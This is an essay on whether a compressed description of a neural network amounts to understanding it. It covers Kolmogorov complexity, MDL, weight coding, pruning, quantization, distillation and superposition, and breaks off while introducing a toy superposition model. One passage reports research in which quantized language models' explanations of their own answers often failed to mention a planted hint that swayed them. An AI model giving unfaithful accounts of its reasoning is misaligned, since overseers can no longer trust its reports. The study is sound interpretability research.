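# Compression and Understanding: Why a Short Description of a Neural Network May Explain Nothing

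## What is being shortened, and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers set by an automatic training process. Engineers can read every number and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network works by studying its internals. Many people in the field think that understanding something is closely related to being able to describe it briefly, or perhaps even the same, because someone who has found the pattern in a mass of detail no longer has to list the detail.

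If understanding is compression, why doesn't a ZIP file of a network's weights count as understanding the network? Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel attributes this question to Jake Mendel, an interpretability researcher, in *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*. ZIP does shrink the file, probably because of how computers store numbers, and Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that it shrinks it more than any current interpretability technique could. But zipping a network doesn't help anyone understand it. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that a useful compressed form must also let a person look up one part without unpacking the rest.

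Mendel himself, with Lee Sharkey and others, wrote a 2025 paper on minimizing "mechanistic description length", which Sharkey discussed in episode *41* of the podcast AXRP (2025). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) follows the philosopher Wilkenfeld in linking compression to comprehension, and holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, characterise explanations by their compressive power and also by their ability to communicate understanding that generalises. A ZIP file has some compressive power but communicates no understanding, so it isn't an explanation on their wording. That leaves open what communicating understanding consists of, and what exactly should be compressed.

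### Four things one might shorten

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. The first layer takes an input, such as an image represented as numbers, multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on through the network. The intermediate results are called activations, and they vary with the input. The network's input-output behaviour is the whole mapping from possible inputs to final outputs.

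ZIP works only on the weights, which it treats as a string of symbols. One reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post objects that the weights matter only for the functions they implement, and gives the example of a 2×2 matrix with the entries 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785. Stored as four 32-bit numbers, the matrix takes up 128 bits. But it rotates the plane by 54 degrees (the reply mistakenly says 36), and nine bits are enough to specify any whole number of degrees. This saving requires the sender and receiver to agree beforehand that the message describes a rotation, and a general-purpose file compressor has no such agreement.

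Someone could instead try to compress the network's behaviour, ignoring how the network produces it. Any smaller program that gives the same answers would then be enough.

A more ambitious target is the computation the network performs on each input in a dataset, meaning which weights act on which activations to produce which further activations. A record of this computation is far larger than the network, because it grows with the number of inputs as well as the number of weights. Sharkey has argued that this computation is the right thing to describe, since one set of weights can carry out different computations depending on the input. On his view, a description can be longer than the network's weight file and still be a compression, because the record it compresses is even longer.

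A short description may also be of the procedure that produced the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They understand the code and teach it to students, who come to understand it too. But they report that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to grasp how the trained network works.

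Given the data, the training procedure can stand in for the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the prequential code, a scheme in which a sender and a receiver share the network's architecture, its starting weights, the training method and a set of unlabelled images. The sender transmits only the labels, in blocks, and encodes each block using the predictions of the network trained on the blocks before it. The receiver repeats the training after each block, so it ends with the same weights as the sender without being sent any. The sender uses more bits to encode the labels than the finished network would have needed, and this excess, the regret, serves as a measure of the network's complexity. In experiments on two standard image collections, Yang and colleagues found that the regret tracked the network's generalization error with correlations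 above 0.9. This kind of length therefore helps predict how well a network will do on new images. But the receiver, like Lillicrap and Kording, has the complete set of weights and still doesn't know how they classify the images.

Another reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post compares the situation to a differential equation. The equation may fit on one line, but finding its trajectories requires integrating it. Adding a term that couples two such equations is easy, but combining their old trajectories does not give those of the combined system. Similarly, someone who has the data, the architecture and the optimizer still has to do a lot of work to find out how the network behaves.

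Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* defends the separate claim that a language model is a compression of its training data. In that claim the network is the short version of the text, whereas Mendel's question is about shortening the network.

### Measuring length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. Lossless compression, such as ZIP, allows the original to be recovered exactly, while lossy compression, such as JPEG, discards some of the information. A lossy description of a network can be acceptable as long as its author states how accurate it is.

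The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the object and then halts. Peter Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives examples of strings that are 10,000 bits long. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. Its Kolmogorov complexity is small, because the program `for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt` prints it and has 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character. Another string records the tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program that prints it is appreciably shorter than one that quotes the whole string, so its Kolmogorov complexity is about 10,000 bits.

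The choice of language generally matters little for long strings. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of a string's shortest programs differ by at most a constant *c*, which is the same for every string. This is because a program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter is placed before it, so *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) treats the constant as the length of an interpreter. It also quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

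A few hundred bits are negligible compared with a file of a billion weights, but large compared with a one-paragraph explanation. Grünwald warns that for small samples the theorem offers little protection against arbitrary details of syntax. Someone could also design a language with a single command that prints the weights of one particular network. In that language, the network's Kolmogorov complexity would be only a few bits. The theorem would still hold, with an enormous *c*, but a person who read the command would learn nothing about the network.

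A further difficulty is that no program can find the shortest program for every string. Practical work therefore uses restricted codes, and usually some version of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. In its simplest, two-part form the rule is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data D with the hypothesis in hand. If H gives probabilities, then L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so data that H makes likely are cheap to encode.

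Suppose a string of 10,000 bits has exactly 2,000 1s and no other pattern. Stating the number of 1s takes 14 bits, enough to specify any number from 0 to 10,000. Encoding the string itself, with a code that gives each bit a 0.2 probability of being 1, uses about 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 for each 0, or roughly 7,219 bits in total.

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given it | Total |
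|---|---|---|---|
| The bits come from a fair coin | about 0 | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| One bit in five is a one | 14 | about 7,219 | about 7,233 |
| The string itself, quoted in full | about 10,000 | 0 | about 10,000 |

MDL selects the biased-coin model. It also separates the 14 bits that describe the regularity from the 7,219 bits that record where the ones fall. This separation is much of MDL's appeal as a model of explanation, because the 14 bits are what a person would want to hear. The other 7,219 bits are noise only relative to this hypothesis, and Grünwald stresses that a better model might always turn up and compress them.

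In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the two-part code to interpretability. The data D are the network's behaviour, and H is the explanation offered for it. Because researchers have the whole network and need not infer it from noisy samples, they don't trade the two terms off. Instead, they look for the least complex explanation that stays above a chosen level of accuracy. They acknowledge that an explanation's complexity is subjective and depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and computational abilities. This is the same problem as the language constant, with the reader in place of the programming language, but it seems to me more serious because nobody has a specification for the reader.

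### Descriptions and explanations

Sharkey distinguishes between a description of a network and an explanation of it. A mathematical description states what the network is in terms of mathematical objects, such as neurons, weights or the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary). "This input switches on features 12, 407 and 9,113" is a mathematical description, and the numbers don't indicate what the features represent. A semantic description adds what the objects do, for instance that feature 407 responds to the gender of nouns. An explanation needs both. A list of the network's weights is a perfectly accurate mathematical description with no semantic part, and compressing the list changes only its length.

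Here, a description is anything from which a person or machine can recover the network, or its behaviour to a stated accuracy. It is an explanation if a person can use it to answer questions about how the network produces that behaviour, including what would happen if part of the network were changed.

A fluent account of a network can be wrong about its mechanism. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. For example, an explanation based on how schoolchildren carry the one could predict every answer of a network that adds numbers, even though the network uses a different method. For this reason, the usual research routine includes a check on the explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues,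 2025) divides the work into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions.

In practice, a person understands a network, or part of one, to the extent that they can answer questions about how it works, predict what an intervention will do, and edit or rebuild a part so that it does a stated job. In Sharkey's noun-gender case, for example, if the label on the feature is right, deleting the feature should leave the network unable to choose the correct definite article. Rebuilding is the hardest of these. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an intermediate language good enough for people to write a strong image recognizer or Go player directly instead of training one, and they say that nobody has such a language.

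Philosophers have reached similar criteria without considering neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a family of accounts, from Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Daniel Wilkenfeld among others, on which people who understand something can do things that others can't. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. De Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they don't. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan deny that the abilities are special, since ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. This dispute is about whether understanding differs in kind from knowledge, and the test can work whichever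 side is right.

The result of the test depends on the question. Someone who has read only the training script can make sensible changes to the architecture or the loss function (the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce). Lillicrap and Kording consider this knowledge far more useful for future alterations than the finished weights. But the same person would not know which weights to change to stop the network from mistaking huskies for wolves.

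Length and intelligibility can therefore vary separately, and everyday life supplies all four combinations.

| | Intelligible | Unintelligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Three rules for never losing at tic-tac-toe | A page of physics in a language the reader doesn't know |
| **Long** | A telephone directory | A compiled program printed out as ones and zeros |

The page of physics comes from a reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post. The person who replied describes the Standard Model written in Chinese as a very compressed account of the universe that they find completely inscrutable. The compiled program comes from *a framing for interpretability*, which contrasts it with a Python file written by a human and argues that converting the program to text in some programming language would not be enough to make it interpretable. A ZIP file of a network's weights is like the page of physics in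 being compressed but unreadable. Unzipping it takes a few seconds, but only produces something like the compiled program.

The telephone directory is the doubtful entry because anyone can use it, but it has no mechanism to understand. Lillicrap and Kording hold that meaningful understanding has so far required compactness. Three rules cover all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They know of no compact way to evaluate a Go position, however, and they expect any short list of rules to leave out much of what a strong player needs.

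## Zipped, pruned, quantized and distilled networks

Engineers compress neural networks to save memory, electricity or waiting time. They judge a compressed network by its answers, and they didn't design their methods to make it easier to understand. The methods are therefore a useful test of whether a shorter description is automatically a better explanation. If it is, compressing a network should also help engineers understand it.

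### Lossless coding

Most recent language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction, and the weight is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

A weight of 0.02, for example, becomes 2⁻⁶ × 1.28125, or about 0.02002. The eight exponent bits distinguish 256 powers of two, most of them too large or too small for any network to need. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) around zero, most of them lie within a small factor of the standard deviation, and a handful of exponents cover nearly all of them. As with the biased coin, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an exponent that occurs with probability p.

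| Size of the weight, in standard deviations | Share of weights | Bits for the exponent | Share × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 4 | under 0.01% | 13.9 | 0.001 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.5% | 4.46 | 0.203 |
| 1 to 2 | 27.2% | 1.88 | 0.511 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 30.0% | 1.74 | 0.521 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 18.6% | 2.43 | 0.451 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 9.8% | 3.35 | 0.328 |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.0% | 4.33 | 0.215 |
| under 1/16 | 5.0% | 5.33 or more | 0.315 |

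The last column adds up to about 2.5 bits. (The table assumes a standard deviation that is a power of two, but other values hardly change the total.) With one bit for the sign and seven for the fraction, a weight needs about 10.5 bits instead of 16. A file of Gaussian noise, which has no mechanism to understand, therefore shrinks to about 66% of its size.

In a reply to *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, John Wentworth guessed that ZIP can compress a trained network mostly for "kinda boring reasons", namely that the weights are roughly Gaussian and standard number formats waste space on Gaussian numbers. An easy test from the same discussion is to zip a trained network and a file of random normal numbers of the same shape, then compare the compression ratios.

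In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) introduced DFloat11, a format that stores bfloat16 weights in less space and reproduces them exactly. They found that each 8-bit exponent in recent language models carries only about 2.6 bits of information, and that only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values are used. The signs and fractions were nearly incompressible. DFloat11 therefore gives common exponents shorter codes and leaves the signs and fractions unchanged. Across 15 models, it reduced the files to between 67.9% and 71.8% of their original size. Llama-3.1-405B shrank from 812 to 551 gigabytes.

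So the trained networks shrank slightly less than random numbers should. Most of the difference seems to come from the five-bit offset that DFloat11 stores for every eight bytes of codewords, which lets a graphics processor decode many stretches at once and adds about 0.2 bits per weight. Eight bits for sign and fraction, 2.6 for the exponent and 0.2 for the offsets make 10.8 bits per weight, and the figure for Llama-3.1-405B is 10.87. Zhang and colleagues did not compress random numbers for comparison, but by this arithmetic training accounts for very little of the saving, so Wentworth's guess looks right for this format.

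The weights may still contain further structure. DFloat11 encodes each exponent separately, so it would miss any pattern that runs across several weights. ZIP does search for repeated strings, but this doesn't seem to save much space. Zhang and colleagues report that ZipNN, an earlier tool built for network weights, compressed models better than zlib, which uses ZIP's method. The person who gave the example of the rotation matrix suspects that ZIP misses a similar saving in networks with superposition, which use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The computation might be sparse when written in terms of those features. The person calls this an intuition and offers no measurements.

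Studying the DFloat11 file reveals that the weights follow a bell-shaped distribution and how widely they spread, but the same shape is common in other networks and in noise. The format divides its codewords into blocks of about two kilobytes, so anyone can recover a particular weight without unpacking the rest of the file, but this only helps someone who already knows what that weight is for.

### Pruning

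Pruning sets a network's less important weights to zero, or removes whole units. Unlike lossless coding, it changes the network, and engineers usually retrain what is left to recover the lost accuracy.

Suppose pruning keeps 16.8% of a network's 16-bit weights. The surviving weights take up 2.7 bits per original weight, and a list of which ones survived takes another 0.65 bits, so the pruned network needs about a fifth of the original space. It seems natural to hope that pruning might also reveal a simpler mechanism.

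In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret, makes no difference, or makes it harder to interpret by forcing the network to squeeze several concepts into each remaining part. In each round, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier. (They write that they removed the largest, which is evidently a slip.) They then reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again.

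Frankle and Bau measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares where a unit responds strongly in an image with human labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap between its responses and some label is more than 5% of the area the two cover together. They applied this to 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three networks trained from different random starts.

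The number of interpretable units and the accuracy both held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined. Removing more than four-fifths of the weights therefore made the network neither more nor less interpretable by this measure. Pruning did change which units were interpretable and which concepts they recognised. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept. Only around 56% of the original labels were therefore still correct, although the total number of interpretable units had barely changed.

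I think the result is good evidence about units and weak evidence about connections. Frankle and Bau removed individual weights and kept every unit, so the pruned network had as many units to label as before. Each unit had fewer inputs, which might make it easier to trace how it works, but network dissection cannot detect that improvement because it measures only what the unit responds to. A count of recognised concepts also doesn't show which concepts the network uses to classify images, as *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023) points out. Two separate questions are whether pruned networks divide into modules and whether networks trained with few connections from the start are easier to follow.

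In one case, reported in *Concept-Monitor* (2023), the number of interpretable neurons rose as pruning went on. The study used the original lottery-ticket procedure, which resets the surviving weights to their random starting values. The procedure is named after the hypothesis that a large network contains a small "winning" subnetwork that could have trained to the same accuracy alone. The neurons were counted after the reset and before any further training, when the surviving values were still random, so the gain must have come from the choice of which weights to zero. The researchers suggest that pruning removes harmful connections and leaves neurons that respond to simple concepts such as colours.

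This exception to the general pattern shows that a pruning mask can contain some of what a network learned in training. But the comparison is with a random network that few people would want to explain. When Frankle and Bau reset and retrained their networks, the advantage did not appear.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, a row of weights shares a scale *s*, and the file records each weight as one of 16 whole numbers *q*, with the weight approximately equal to *s* × *q*. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.0237 is stored as 2 and read back as 0.02. At four bits per weight, Llama-3.1-405B would need about 200 gigabytes instead of 810, plus a little for the scales.

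The quantized network has the same layers, units and connections as the original, but its weights are rounded. Rounding 405 billion weights is unlikely to make them easier for a person to understand. It is more useful to ask whether an existing explanation of the original network still holds after rounding.

Quantization often leaves a network's internal organization largely unchanged, at least by coarse measures. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) counted dead neurons, whose activations stay at or near zero throughout a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, their share was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at four. The paper also counted the neurons that contributed most to the predictions. A fall in this number might be a sign of simplification, since there would be fewer neurons to explain. At four bits, it fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B but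 rose from 966 to 1,104 in the smaller Phi-2. Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change and no consistent direction across models.

Finer measures show more damage. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran the same text through full-precision networks and their quantized versions. He applied the same sparse autoencoders, built for the full-precision networks, to both and checked whether each feature still rose and fell on the same words. In Gemma-2-2B, rounding the weights to seven bits slightly improved perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, but degraded 18.7% of the active features. At six bits, only 51.3% survived. Most of the others were blurred, and few were lost completely. Pruning the networks to the same perplexity as the quantized versions damaged mostly the same features.

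These figures measure how well a sparse autoencoder trained on the original network fits the rounded one. A new autoencoder trained on the rounded network might find features that are just as readable, but Duan kept the original autoencoder fixed and so could not test this. Still, if someone labels features in the original network and then deploys the rounded version, the labels will no longer fully apply, and they can't tell this from the usual quality score.

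*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) reports a similar drift in image classifiers. It uses two methods to highlight the parts of an image behind a decision. LIME alters parts of the image and measures how the output changes, and Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients. Across five architectures, the highlighted regions were closer to the full-precision network's at eight bits than at four, even where accuracy hardly differed. The size of the effect varied a lot, and for DenseNet161 it was close to zero on one Grad-CAM measure.

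Outputs can hide internal damage partly because the rest of the network compensates. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, find Mary's name and raise its score. Other heads normally lower it again. Gupta and colleagues rounded ten of the name-finding heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to four bits, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to Mary's lead over John fell by 1.70 logits (the network's raw score units), but the lead itself fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the network made up about two-thirds of the loss.

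An account of how the original network finds the name would therefore need correcting before it applied to the rounded one, even if both answer "Mary". Model size seems to affect how much of an internal change shows up in the output. In a related experiment, Gupta and colleagues switched heads off completely, removing half a logit of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model made up the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model's output still fell by 0.38 logits. The study covers one narrow task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

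Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked models to explain their own answers, both by justifying them in words and by producing counterfactuals, small edits to an input that should change the answer. They compared full-precision models with versions quantized to four and eight bits. Forty-eight native English speakers rated explanations from three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model for coherence and trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Quantization lowered these ratings by up to 8.5%. Other language models used as judges did not agree with the human raters to any significant degree.

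Sometimes the explanations improved. On a set of health questions, an automatic error-scoring tool found fewer faults in the explanations of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at four bits than at full precision. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding may make a model's language simpler and more consistent. If so, compression would make the model's prose easier to read, but not the network itself, and the prose could still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answers.

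Wang and colleagues tested whether quantization makes a model's explanations less faithful. In one test, they planted a misleading hint in the prompt and checked whether the explanation mentioned its influence. The 14-billion-parameter model's faithfulness rate fell from 90% to 42% under one 4-bit method. In a second test, they compared the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, and the same quantized model scored better than the original. On average, the declines in faithfulness were small, at 3.9% for explanations in words and 1.5% for counterfactuals. Since the two tests can give such different results for the same model, I wouldn't put much weight on the averages.

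### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. For each input *x*, the teacher produces a probability for every possible answer, and training adjusts the student to reduce

L = average over *x* of D(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they separate. The formula contains nothing about the steps in between. Any student that gives the right probabilities gets a perfect score, whatever method it uses, and a student with half the layers may be unable to copy the teacher's method even if that would help.

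Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the internal workings of distilled models with those of their teachers. Their main pair was GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and its student DistilGPT2 (six layers, 82 million). They gave both models sequences of increasing numbers embedded in filler words and asked for the next number. For each model, they identified the attention heads that mattered for this task and worked out what each one did. They then disabled these heads one at a time and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the correct number and for the last number in the sequence.

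| Job of the head | Change in GPT-2 | Change in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice repeated elements | −28% | no such head |
| Detect the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Carry the numbers to the final position | −42% | −73% |
| Find the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student kept three of the four jobs but relied much more heavily on the single head that did each one. It also merged two late layers of the teacher, which help compute the next number, into one layer that resembles both. Another teacher layer slightly favours repeating the last number, which is a mistake, and the student has no layer like it.

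Whether this makes the student easier to understand depends on what the researcher is doing. The student has fewer parts to examine and lacks the backup heads that soften the effect of a deletion in the teacher. A researcher who looks for important heads by disabling them would find the student's more easily, and wouldn't have to explain a layer that works against the right answer. But a layer that does the work of two is harder to label. More importantly, the explanation would cover only the student. DistilGPT2 lacks the head that detects repeated elements in GPT-2, so studying it wouldn't show how GPT-2 detects them.

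Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well a student's internal parts match its teacher's, with 1 as a perfect match. They argue that similar outputs are a poor guide to this score. On the number task, the leads of GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 differ by 2.20 logits, and the pair scores 0.95. The leads of BERT, another language model, and its student DistilBERT differ by only 0.88 logits, yet the pair scores lower, at 0.89. But the BERT pair's outputs are close partly because neither model does the task well. DistilBERT on average leans toward the wrong number, and BERT leans only slightly toward the right one. This makes the example weaker evidence than the direct comparison of heads and layers.

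If the student needs to share the teacher's mechanism, the training objective has to reward that. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term that rewards the student for matching the teacher's relevant internal components as well as its outputs. The resulting students used mechanisms closer to the teacher's and performed better than students trained on outputs alone. An explanation of the teacher is then more likely to apply to the student. But someone still has to produce that explanation, because copying a mechanism into a smaller network doesn't explain it.

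### A random seed and a few numbers

A far shorter description is possible if the network's designer plans for it. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). Ordinary training adjusts every weight separately. Their method fixes the starting weights θ₀ and a large random matrix P, and trains only a short list of numbers *v*:

θ = θ₀ + P*v*.

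Each entry of *v* moves all the weights at once along one randomly chosen direction. The intrinsic dimension of the task is the length of the shortest *v* that still allows training to reach close to normal performance. Both θ₀ and P can come from a random number generator, so anyone with the seed can recreate them. If *v* has 1,000 entries of 16 bits each, the seed, a short program and the 2,000 bytes of *v* are enough to rebuild the network, even if it has millions of weights.

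The 2,000 bytes don't help anyone understand how the network works. The seventh entry of *v*, for example, sets how far to move in a randomly chosen direction, and doesn't represent any feature or step of the computation. The only way to find out what the entry does is to rebuild the network and study it.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, apply a similar idea to a network that already works. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and train it further on school mathematics problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

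W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly W acts on them. TinyLoRA keeps only the top two directions. The P matrices are small, random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which several weight matrices share. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a follow-up, reports that for the same model, LoRA, the standard method of this type, trains at least 2.5 million parameters, and LoRA-XS, a smaller variant, trains at least 196. The follow-up's version of TinyLoRA uses one list of numbers for all the adapted matrices, so changing any number in the list changes every adapted matrix.

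With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, the model scored about 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It is unclear how much of that came from the training, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a results table that takes its baselines from another study. The gain is therefore either 15 percentage points or fewer than four. Training the 13 numbers raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2.

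The 26 bytes describe a change to a network rather than a whole network, so the title is easy to misread. Running the result also requires the original model, which takes up about 15 gigabytes. The 26 bytes are the description length of the new network given the old one. The same 13 numbers would almost certainly be useless if added to a different model, since they refer to directions in the original model's matrices.

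In this case, though, the short length is informative. Thirteen 16-bit numbers make 208 bits, so with everything else fixed, training could produce at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model. Writing down a method for solving word problems from nothing would take far more than 208 bits, so most of the ability must already have been in the 7.6 billion weights. Morris and colleagues offer the same idea as a theory, and suggest that training may mainly change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions.

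The type of training matters too. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns only whether each answer was right. With four attempts, each problem supplies at most four bits of useful information. When they trained the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions, the model reached only 83%. They suspect that imitation forces the model to absorb more irrelevant detail from the solutions than 13 parameters can hold.

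The size of the update limits what training can have added, and that limit can't be learned from the original weights alone. But the size doesn't show what the update switched on. That depends on how the 13 numbers interact with the original weights, which are as numerous and as hard to read as before.

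## Why the shortest description is often the hardest to use

The shortest description of a whole network in the previous section, a random seed and a short list of trained numbers, was also one of the least readable. Short descriptions tend to be hard to use for two reasons. A code that wastes no bits looks like noise, so a reader has no pattern to start from. A short description can also leave nearly all the work to whoever unpacks it.

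### Codes with no pattern left

Let *p* be a shortest program that prints some object, and suppose that another program, *q*, prints *p*. Then "run *q*, and run whatever it prints" is also a program for the object. Its length is |*q*| + *c*, where |*q*| is the length of *q* in bits and *c* is the cost of the extra instruction. No program for the object is shorter than *p*, so

|*q*| + *c* ≥ |*p*|, and therefore |*q*| ≥ |*p*| − *c*.

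Compressing a shortest program can therefore save at most *c* bits. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves a general version of this and concludes that shortest programs are random strings. In this theory, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string prints it. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* calls such strings patternless, since anyone who found a pattern could use it to shorten the string. For example, a long palindrome isn't random, because a program can store half of it and print that half forwards, then backwards. A long string in which at most a third of the bits are zeros isn't random either. Per Martin-Löf proved in 1965 that incompressible strings pass every statistical test that a computer could carry out, up to a constant allowance.

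The theorem doesn't rule out a short, clear explanation of something simple, because its constant may be hundreds of bits, and Grünwald's easily read program for repeating 0001 is only 344 bits long. The theorem matters when even the shortest description is millions of bits long, as it may be for a network that stores a lot of information about the world.

Someone replying to *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* imagines taking a maximally compressed code and shuffling its bits. All the information is still there, but nobody can read it without undoing the shuffle, and there is no pattern to suggest how. They add that the compressibility of neural networks in some ways proves that a simple model exists, but doesn't reveal an understandable one.

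A ten-letter message shows the effect. Suppose a sender uses only the letters A, E and T, all equally likely, and wants to send TATEATETEA ("Tate ate tea" without the spaces). A plain code could use 00 for A, 01 for E and 10 for T, leaving 11 unused. The message then takes 20 bits.

Arithmetic coding, which is close to optimal, turns the whole message into one number between 0 and 1. It divides the range into a part for each letter, keeps the part for the first letter, divides that part again for the second letter, and so on. With three equally likely letters, this is the same as writing the message as a fraction in base three, with A as 0, E as 1 and T as 2. The ten letters narrow the range to between about 0.75664 and 0.75666. Sixteen bits, 1100000110110100, are enough to specify a number in that range.

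If the first bit flips on the way, the receiver reads the following.

| Code | Length | Message received |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits per letter | 20 bits | AATEATETEA |
| Arithmetic code | 16 bits | ATATTEAATT |

All ten letters of the arithmetic version are wrong. If the tenth bit flips instead, the receiver reads TATEEAATTE, whose first four letters are correct. The plain code confines the damage to one letter and sometimes exposes it. For example, flipping its second bit produces 11, which stands for no letter, so the receiver knows there is an error. In the arithmetic code, every string of 16 bits stands for some message, so a damaged message looks as valid as an intact one. The plain code's protection comes from its four extra bits.

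Huffman codes, which give each letter its own codeword and use shorter codewords for common letters, usually recover better from a flipped bit than arithmetic codes because the decoder tends to find the correct codeword boundaries again. When one such code encodes "see the tree" in 28 bits, flipping the fifth bit makes it decode as "srreehe tree".

Ordinary English is highly redundant. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) cites a result in which Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed English text to about a twelfth of its size. This redundancy is why readers can cope with misprints. Readable computer code is redundant too. If a single flipped bit turns `print` into `prhnt`, the computer will reject the line and a programmer will see at once what it should be.

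The same paper tested whether a language model can learn from text after compression has removed most of its redundancy. The researchers trained a small model on raw text, used its predictions to compress a large text collection by arithmetic coding, and trained models with up to two billion parameters on the result. The larger models predicted the next piece of compressed text no better than chance. They also failed when the researchers replaced the small model with a fixed table of frequencies, which left far more redundancy in the compressed text. This suggests that the main obstacle was the arithmetic code itself.

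In another test, the researchers gave a model the compressed version of a passage and trained it to write out the original. It got 76.98% of the characters right. A model that never saw the compressed version got 76.86% by guessing each character from the ones before it. The compressed text contained everything needed for a perfect score, but the model didn't use it.

The researchers then restarted the code after every 16 bits, so that each short stretch could be decoded alone. The model now got 95.30% right. Restarting weakens the compression, and in the experiments, the longer the stretches were, the better they compressed and the harder they were to learn from. These results show that a learner can have all the information and still be unable to use it. But the experiments used text and language models, so they only suggest what would happen if a person tried to read a tightly coded network.

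### Features that share dimensions

Because a network has a limited number of dimensions, training can compress what the network represents, even though training doesn't look for the shortest description of the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied how this happens in networks small enough to understand completely.

They used artificial data made up of features, which stand for properties of an input such as a floppy ear or a curve. Each feature had a strength between 0 and 1 and was usually absent. The network had to squeeze *n* features into *m* hidden dimensions and then recover them:

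h = W*x*, *x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + *b*).

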